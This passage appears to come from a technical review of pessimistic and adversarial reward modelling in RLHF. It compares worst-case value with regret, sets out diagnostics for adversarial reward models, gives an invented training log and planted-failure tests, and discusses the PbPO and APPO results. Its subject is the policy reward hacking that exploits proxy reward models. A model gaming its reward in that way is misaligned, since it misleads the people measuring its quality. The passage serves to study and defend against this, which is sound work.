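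Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy if the proxy ranks all responses correctly. This assumption removes most of the reason for robustness, since always picking the proxy's top response would then be optimal. When the ranking is wrong, the regret policy can earn less. Suppose δ is 4 and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, which is the opposite of the proxy's order but still inside the ball. The uniform policy then earns 1 and the regret policy earns 0.5.

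Their experiments give more direct evidence. The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the prompts came from a public dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. The proxy was a reward model with 184 million parameters, and a larger reward model served as the gold reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs. Each method trained for 300 updates without a KL penalty, with five random seeds. The table gives the highest gold reward during training and the proxy reward at the same point, both as improvements over the starting policy.

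| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

No method in the table trains an adversarial reward model. The regret method calculates a bonus from each sampled response's proxy reward and probability, and adds it to GRPO's rewards. In the simpler version, the most threatening response in the sample gets the whole bonus. In the best version, all the sampled responses share the bonus, with larger shares for the threatening ones, and δ increases as the policy moves away from its starting point.

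The gap between 0.79 and 1.43 overstates the effect of replacing value with regret, because the best regret method also used a growing δ and the shared bonus, while the worst-case-value method used a fixed δ. The simpler regret method reached 1.17, well above worst-case value but slightly below PPO and GRPO, so regret alone did not beat ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also used the gold reward to label the proxy's fine-tuning data and to choose settings, so it was less independent than a gold reward should be.

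The advantage also depended on the proxy's quality. The methods performed much more alike with a proxy that agreed with the gold reward on 95.2% of pairs, as expected when there is little error to correct.

The worst-case-value run and the best regret run ended with almost the same proxy reward and KL divergence, although their gold rewards differed by 0.64. Excessive pessimism therefore does not always produce a low proxy score or keep the policy at its starting point. The result is evidence against a plain sum-norm ball without a reference policy, but much weaker evidence about confidence sets built from preference data.

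### What worst-case value still offers

Maximizing worst-case relative value protects against doing worse than the reference policy, but minimizing worst-case regret does not. In the example with A, B and C and a slack of 1.92 nats, the policy that maximizes worst-case value almost always answers A. One reward model in the set scores C about 3.1 above A, and another scores A about 2.0 above C, so always answering A risks a regret of about 3.1 and always answering C risks about 2.0. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret answers C 61% of the time and A otherwise, which limits the regret to about 1.2.

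This policy mostly gives C, the response that annotators compared only four times, because C might turn out to be excellent. If C's true score is −0.96, the lowest credible value, the policy does worse than always answering B. Regret makes sense if missing an improvement is as bad as causing an equal loss. If the reference policy is already acceptable and a decline would be harmful, worst-case relative value is the better criterion.

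In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue for using worst-case value over a set of reward functions that the data do shape. They split the preference data into separate parts and train a policy on each. Each policy implies a reward function, and the method gives every response the lowest of these rewards, after an adjustment for each prompt. For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove a guarantee that, like Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, requires good coverage only of the comparison policy. Methods without pessimism generally need the data to cover every candidate policy.

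The minimum is informative here because the policies disagree most where the data don't determine the answer. Barla and colleagues also find that the best number of policies is the smallest that guarantees pessimism, since each additional policy can only lower the minimum. In their experiments on language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, the method consistently improved on ordinary direct preference optimization.

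However, a small set of candidates is not always enough for a safe decision. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem with only four candidate value functions, one of them correct. Each of two first moves leads to a different end state. The best final action appears in the data for one end state, but in the other it is one of two actions that nobody tried. Both end states have the same best possible value, and only a tiny difference in immediate reward reveals which first move leads to the safe one. The learner may need a very large dataset to find out, even though the data cover the optimal policy.

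Their solution is a regret game with a correction for coverage. The adversary picks a plausible model of the environment and is scored on the learner's regret, minus a penalty if the data poorly support that model's own best policy. In the example with A, B and C, such a penalty would lower the adversary's score for choosing reward models that rank C far above A, because the best policy under those models always answers C, which the data barely tested. Liu, Snyder and Wei study reinforcement learning from logged actions and rewards, so the idea would need adapting to preference data.

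### Averaging over plausible rewards

Another weakness of a hard minimum is that one strange reward model can determine the result. Suppose 99% of the plausible reward models give the policy's response a lead of 1, and the remaining 1% are style detectors that subtract 5 from that lead. The minimum is −4, the same as if every plausible model were a style detector.

Hahami and colleagues propose a softer rule. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over the rewards that a response might deserve. An adversary may choose a different distribution but pays a cost c for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The resulting effective reward is

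−c ln E[e^(−r/c)],

where the expectation uses the original distribution. As c grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as c shrinks, it approaches the minimum. In the example with 1% style detectors, it is 0.91 at c = 5 and 0.09 at c = 1.

The soft rule also reflects how many reward models give a low score, which the minimum does not. Suppose nine of ten reward models score a response at 2 and one scores it at −1. The minimum is −1, and it would still be −1 if nine models gave the low score and one gave 2. At c = 1, the soft rule gives an effective reward of 0.93 in the first case and −0.90 in the second.

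If the distribution is normal with mean m and variance v, the formula simplifies to m − v/(2c). Subtracting a multiple of an ensemble's variance from its mean is already common practice, and this formula sets the multiple to 1/(2c). For other distributions, the simplified formula can be far too pessimistic. For nine scores of 2 and one of −1, it gives −2.35 at c = 0.1, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the exact formula gives −0.77. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simplified formula for small ensembles, because a few models aren't enough to estimate the rest of the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

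Soft pessimism reduces the influence of strange reward models but doesn't remove it. If the 1% of style detectors subtract 50 instead of 5, the effective reward at c = 1 is about −44, close to the minimum of −49. The rewards therefore still need a bound, or a distribution that makes extreme penalties very unlikely. As with a hard minimum, each reward model's scores should first be measured relative to the reference policy's responses.

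The method also requires a distribution that is wide where the reward model is wrong. A single Bradley–Terry reward model provides no distribution, and Hahami and colleagues point out that its training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. They suggest training on graded preferences to improve calibration, but their argument is theoretical and they don't test it on a trained policy. An ensemble provides a distribution, but its members can share an error, as they did with answers in list format. The variance is then small on the responses that the policy has learned to exploit.

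## Reading the checks together

The held-out gap, the two rank agreements and the share of the attainable shift should all come from the same saved adversary and frozen policy. The log should record the slack next to them.

### Patterns and diagnoses

In the table, "within slack" refers to the slack per training pair, and "like refits" means the adversary reordered responses about as much as a bootstrap refit of the proxy would. The percentages are rough guides that nobody has tested as thresholds.

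| Held-out gap | Tau, well-covered pairs | Tau, policy samples | Share of attainable shift | Likely diagnosis | Innocent explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within slack | Like refits | Below refits | 50–100% | Working adversary | None needed | Label pairs of policy responses that the two models order differently |
| About 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Under 20% | Toothless | The slack is too generous, which overstates the attainable shift | Freeze the policy and continue the adversary's training |
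| About 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 100%, but the shift is tiny | Features too coarse to separate exploits from good answers | Plentiful data left little to correct | Estimate the attainable shift again from refits |
| About 0 or negative | Near 1 | Near 1 | Over 50% | The adversary only shrank the margins | The proxy was overconfident | Rescale both models' margins and repeat the checks |
| Above slack | Below refits | Below refits | Over 100% | Outside the set, and vacuous if far outside | The slack is too small | Read the held-out pairs whose loss rose most |
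| About 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 among policy responses, reversed against reference responses | Far over 100% | Vacuous inside the set, such as a style detector | The policy's responses really are worse | Label about 20 policy responses against reference responses, then pairs of policy responses |
| Above slack | Below refits | Like refits | Under 20% | Failed optimization, which damaged the fit without lowering the policy's value | The policy has changed since the adversary last trained | Measure the shift on earlier versions of the policy |
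| Within slack | Uneven across prompts | Uneven across prompts | About 50% | Vacuous on some prompts, toothless on others | Coverage differs between prompts | Repeat every check for each type of prompt |

A copy of the proxy and a style detector can have the same held-out gap and the same tau on well-covered pairs. Only the reward shift, or tau between policy and reference responses, distinguishes them.

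### Failures that averages conceal

The confidence set limits the total preference loss, so an adversary can use nearly all its slack on one type of prompt. Suppose that legal questions make up 20% of the prompts in policy training but only 50 of the 5,000 recorded pairs, and that the slack is 20 nats. The quadratic approximation could give these figures:

| | Legal prompts | Other prompts | All prompts |
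|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, intended adversary | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Shift, trained adversary | 3.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Excess loss, intended adversary (nats) | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Excess loss, trained adversary (nats) | 19.2 | 0.1 | 19.3 |

The trained adversary contradicts the annotators on legal prompts and has barely moved on the others, even though it seems acceptable in the last column, where it is inside the set and achieves half the attainable shift. On legal prompts, its loss is 0.38 nats per pair above the proxy's. Scoring all responses equally would add only about 0.1 nats if the proxy's loss is 0.6, so the adversary must be preferring responses that the annotators rejected.

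One overall figure does hint at the problem, because an efficient adversary could have used the same 19.3 nats to shift the policy's relative value by 1.39, twice as far as this one did. Finding out where the loss went requires splitting the readings by topic, response length or distance from the recorded responses. It is best to choose the groups in advance, because among 20 groups at least one will usually cross a 5% threshold by chance.

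### A training log with four checkpoints

The next example is also invented. An adversary with a linear head trains on 5,000 preference pairs, with another 4,000 held out. The slack is 20 nats, or 0.0040 per training pair. Five bootstrap refits have a tau of 0.87 to 0.92 with the proxy on the held-out pairs. Their lowest tau on the current policy's samples is in parentheses.

| | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,500 | Step 2,000 |
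|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight β | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Excess training loss (nats) | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| Held-out gap (nats per pair) | 0.0020 | 0.0066 | 0.0000 | 0.0023 |
| Tau, held-out pairs | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Tau, policy samples | 0.48 (0.63) | 0.24 (0.58) | 0.95 (0.52) | 0.41 (0.54) |
| Relative value, proxy | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Relative value, adversary | 0.7 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
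| Reward shift | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Attainable shift | 1.26 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 2.37 |
| Share of attainable shift | 79% | 137% | 16% | 85% |

At step 500 the adversary is healthy. Its excess loss is within the slack, it orders the held-out pairs in about the same way as a refit would, and it reorders the policy's samples much more than any refit does. The policy still has a positive relative value under the adversarial reward.

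By step 1,000 the adversary is outside the set, although no setting changed. The policy moved towards responses that the data cover less well, and the standard error of its relative value rose from 0.20 to 0.35. With β fixed, this tripled both the shift and the excess loss. The held-out gap of 0.0066 has a standard error of about 0.0019, so by itself it is weak evidence that the adversary crossed the limit of 0.0040. The excess training loss shows that it did, because 37.5 nats is above the limit of 20. Because the adversary now values the policy below the reference, further training would push the policy back towards the reference.

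The engineer responds by multiplying β by ten, which is far too much. The formula β = √(q/(2ζ)), where q is the squared standard error and ζ the slack, gives 0.055 for the policy at step 1,000. With β at 0.4, the adversary at step 1,500 is toothless. It achieves only 16% of the attainable shift, and tau on the policy's samples is far above tau for the refits. The policy's proxy value has climbed to 3.4. Someone who watched only the preference loss would call this the best checkpoint of the four, since the held-out gap is zero and tau on the held-out pairs is 0.98.

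For the policy at step 1,500, the formula gives a β of 0.063. The engineer sets it to 0.07 to leave a margin, and by step 2,000 all the readings are back to normal. From here on, recomputing β every few hundred steps would be more sensible than waiting for the next alarm.

The ratio of shift to excess loss equals 2β at all four checkpoints, where 2β is 0.08 at the first two, 0.8 at the third and 0.14 at the last. The adversary therefore solved its game each time, so more reward updates would have changed nothing.

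The policy may be unhealthy even if the adversary is healthy at step 2,000. It trained for up to 500 steps against something close to the proxy and may have kept habits it learned then. Restarting the policy from step 500 with a better β is safer. If that takes too much compute, people can compare responses from the two versions instead.

### Planting failures

The checks are worth testing on known bad adversaries before anyone relies on their readings. Two deliberately broken runs cover the extremes.

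The first run trains the adversary without the preference loss (β = 0). The shift should grow until a bound on the rewards stops it or training ends, and the held-out loss should rise above 0.693 nats per pair, the loss of a model that scores everything equally. Tau on the held-out pairs may become negative if the policy has learned to write what annotators like, because an adversary that penalizes whatever distinguishes the policy's responses will then penalize the preferred responses too.

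In the second run the adversary stays fixed at the proxy, so the held-out gap and the shift must be exactly 0, and tau must be 1 apart from ties. Any other result means the measurement has a bug. For example, the two models may have received different prompt formats, or one may have run with dropout still active (dropout randomly disables units and is meant only for training). The run also produces a policy trained on the plain proxy, which serves as the control for reward hacking.

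Catching two extreme failures says little about mild ones. Milder failures are easy to make by mixing scores:

mixed reward = proxy + t × (adversary − proxy).

This works for neural networks too, since it only requires adding their outputs. The shift is exactly t times the adversary's, and the excess loss is about t² times the adversary's. With the adversary from step 500, t = 0.25 gives a share of 20% and an excess loss of 0.8 nats, while t = 2 gives 158% and 50 nats. With 4,000 pairs, the held-out gap can't distinguish the weaker mixture (t = 0.25) from the proxy, but the share can.

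A third kind of failure has to be planted separately, because neither run nor any mixture of a sound adversary with the proxy produces it. Subtracting 5 from the reward of every response longer than any recorded one creates this failure, a style detector inside the confidence set.

The person who reads the results shouldn't know which adversaries are broken. The number of planted failures also matters. If the checks catch five out of five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If they catch 30 out of 30, the limit falls to about 10%, provided the failures are independent and resemble the ones that occur in practice.

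### PbPO's penalty sweep and ablations

Jia's experiments come close to the two planted runs. The online method, preference-based policy optimization (PbPO), collects new comparisons while the policy trains. At the start of each round, the previous round's policy becomes the new reference policy. A second policy, the enhancer, then learns to produce responses that differ from the reference policy's in the directions that earlier comparisons covered least. GPT-4 judges 32 pairs, each with one response from the enhancer and one from the reference policy, and the pairs join the dataset. The main policy and the adversarial reward model then play the penalized game.

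The policies were LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B, evaluated by their accuracy on five benchmarks: BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), AGIEval (exam questions), ARC-C (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (math word problems). The table gives the average over the five, each run with three random seeds.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4% | 63.6% |
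| PPO on a fixed preference dataset | 49.2% | 67.2% |
| Online PPO, 300 rounds | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| PbPO, one reward per response, 300 rounds | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| PbPO, one reward per token, 300 rounds | 57.6% | 72.4% |

Jia then varied the penalty weight β with LLaMA2-7B, testing 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1. At 0, which matches the planted run without preference loss, the reward model "fails to learn effectively". Every positive value gave steadier improvement, with 0.04 and 0.1 performing best and about equally well.

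A second experiment resembles the run with the adversary fixed at the proxy. Each round, it fits the reward model to the preferences collected so far, then optimizes the policy on that model without an adversarial step. Its accuracy was markedly lower than the full method's. Removing the enhancer also lowered the final accuracy, but by less. The online PPO baseline also refits an ordinary reward model each round, and ended 7.2 points below PbPO on LLaMA2-7B. Because it lacks the enhancer too, the gap can't be attributed to the adversary alone.

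These results suggest that both extremes are harmful, but they don't show where the boundaries are. The largest β in the sweep was one of the two best, so the sweep stopped before the penalty became too strong. A weight of 0.1 probably didn't make the adversary toothless, because if it had, the run would have resembled the one without an adversarial step. That inference is loose, since removing the step also changes how the reward model and the policy alternate.

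Accuracy can't replace the three checks. It may rise because the adversary blocked reward hacking, the enhancer found more informative comparisons, or training was more stable. The moving reference policy makes accuracy even harder to interpret. A vacuous adversary drives a policy back to its reference, which in PbPO is the previous round's policy. Accuracy should therefore stall, as it also would if the policy had simply stopped learning.

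The effect of a fixed β may also change during a run. Jia's formula sums the preference loss over all pairs collected so far, and their number grows from 32 to 9,600. If the code does the same, the preference term weighs about 300 times as much in the last round as in the first. The adversary could then start almost unconstrained and end close to the proxy, and neither condition would be detectable from final accuracy.

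The online design allows a held-out test without extra labeling. Before each round's 32 new pairs enter the dataset, the previous round's adversary and a proxy fitted to the same earlier data could both predict their labels. Twenty rounds would supply 640 test pairs. Because the enhancer selects for poorly covered comparisons, both models would do worse on these pairs than on ordinary held-out pairs, so refits would have to provide the baseline.

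### Which checks the papers report

The experiments on the four methods in the table include almost none of these measurements. The four are PET, PbPO, APPO, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet's method for minimizing worst-case regret.

| Method | Adversary's preference loss | Rank agreement with the proxy | Reward shift | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET, Xu and colleagues | As low as the proxy's, without a figure | No | No | Win rates, KL divergence, sentiment scores |
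| PbPO, Jia | No | No | No | Task accuracy |
| APPO, Kang and Oh | No | No | No | Task success rates |
| Worst-case regret, Wang and colleagues | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Gold reward, proxy reward, KL divergence |

The last row differs because the regret method doesn't train an adversarial reward model. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they measured the loss on training or held-out pairs.

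Success rates can be a poor guide to the quality of a reward. With 500 comparisons on a dial-turning task, APPO succeeded in 81% of attempts, while a standard offline method trained on the true reward succeeded in 75%. APPO's learned reward can't be more accurate than the true one, so the advantage must come from other parts of the training.

Some of the missing checks would have required little extra work. For example, Kang and Oh's proxy is an ensemble of three networks, and the disagreement among them would give a first estimate of how much reordering to expect without an adversary.

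### What a gold-reward simulation would add

In a gold-reward simulation, a trusted reward model labels the training pairs instead of annotators. The researcher then knows the true reward of every response, including those that only the policy produces, and can answer questions that the three checks leave open.

One check is whether the confidence set contains the true (gold) reward. It does if the gold reward's loss on the training pairs exceeds the proxy's by no more than the slack. Drawing new labels for the same pairs 100 times and refitting the proxy each time would show how often this holds. If the set contains the gold reward in only 60 of the 100 repetitions, the slack is too small for a 95% guarantee.

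The simulation can also test whether the adversary's estimate is a lower bound, and how tight it is. At step 2,000 of the invented log, the policy's relative value was 2.9 under the proxy and 0.9 under the adversary. If the policy's gold value is 1.5, the bound holds and is 0.6 below the gold value. If the gold value is 0.2, the adversary's estimate was too high, even though its readings looked healthy.

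The most useful comparison is between how much the proxy overrates each response, relative to the reference responses, and how much the adversary lowers that response's score. A high correlation within prompts means that the adversary is penalizing the right responses. A style detector would have a correlation near zero among the policy's responses, however large its average penalty.

Two of the papers already had suitable data. Xu and colleagues knew the true reward in their movie-review task. Kang and Oh derived their labels from a simulator's true reward, which they could have compared with the reward implied by the adversary's value function on every recorded trajectory. However, Kang and Oh's labels lack the random variation that the slack is supposed to allow for, because an artificial annotator always chose the better of two 25-step segments if their true rewards differed by more than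 12.5, and otherwise declared a tie. A simulation of the confidence set should therefore draw its labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

A simulation is only as reliable as its gold reward. If the gold model and the proxy share a pretrained network, they may overrate the same responses, and the adversary will then seem wrong when it correctly scores those responses lower.

One could also choose β by picking the policy with the highest gold reward. In a simulation this takes only computing time, but in a real project a panel of people provides the gold reward, and each comparison requires a new label. Suppose five values of β produce five policies that each win about 40% of comparisons with human answers. To detect a 3-point difference between two policies at two standard errors, annotators would have to judge about 2,100 responses per policy, or roughly 10,700 in all. That is more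 than twice the 5,000 pairs that trained the reward model in the log, and adding those labels to the training data might improve the policy more than a better β would.

Labels used to choose β also can't provide an unbiased score for the winner. If all five policies are equally good, the winner will look about 1.2 points better than it is, so the final evaluation needs another set of labels. The three checks can reduce the labeling expense because they reuse existing held-out pairs. If they rule out three of the five weights, annotators need to compare only two policies, which takes about 4,300 judgments.
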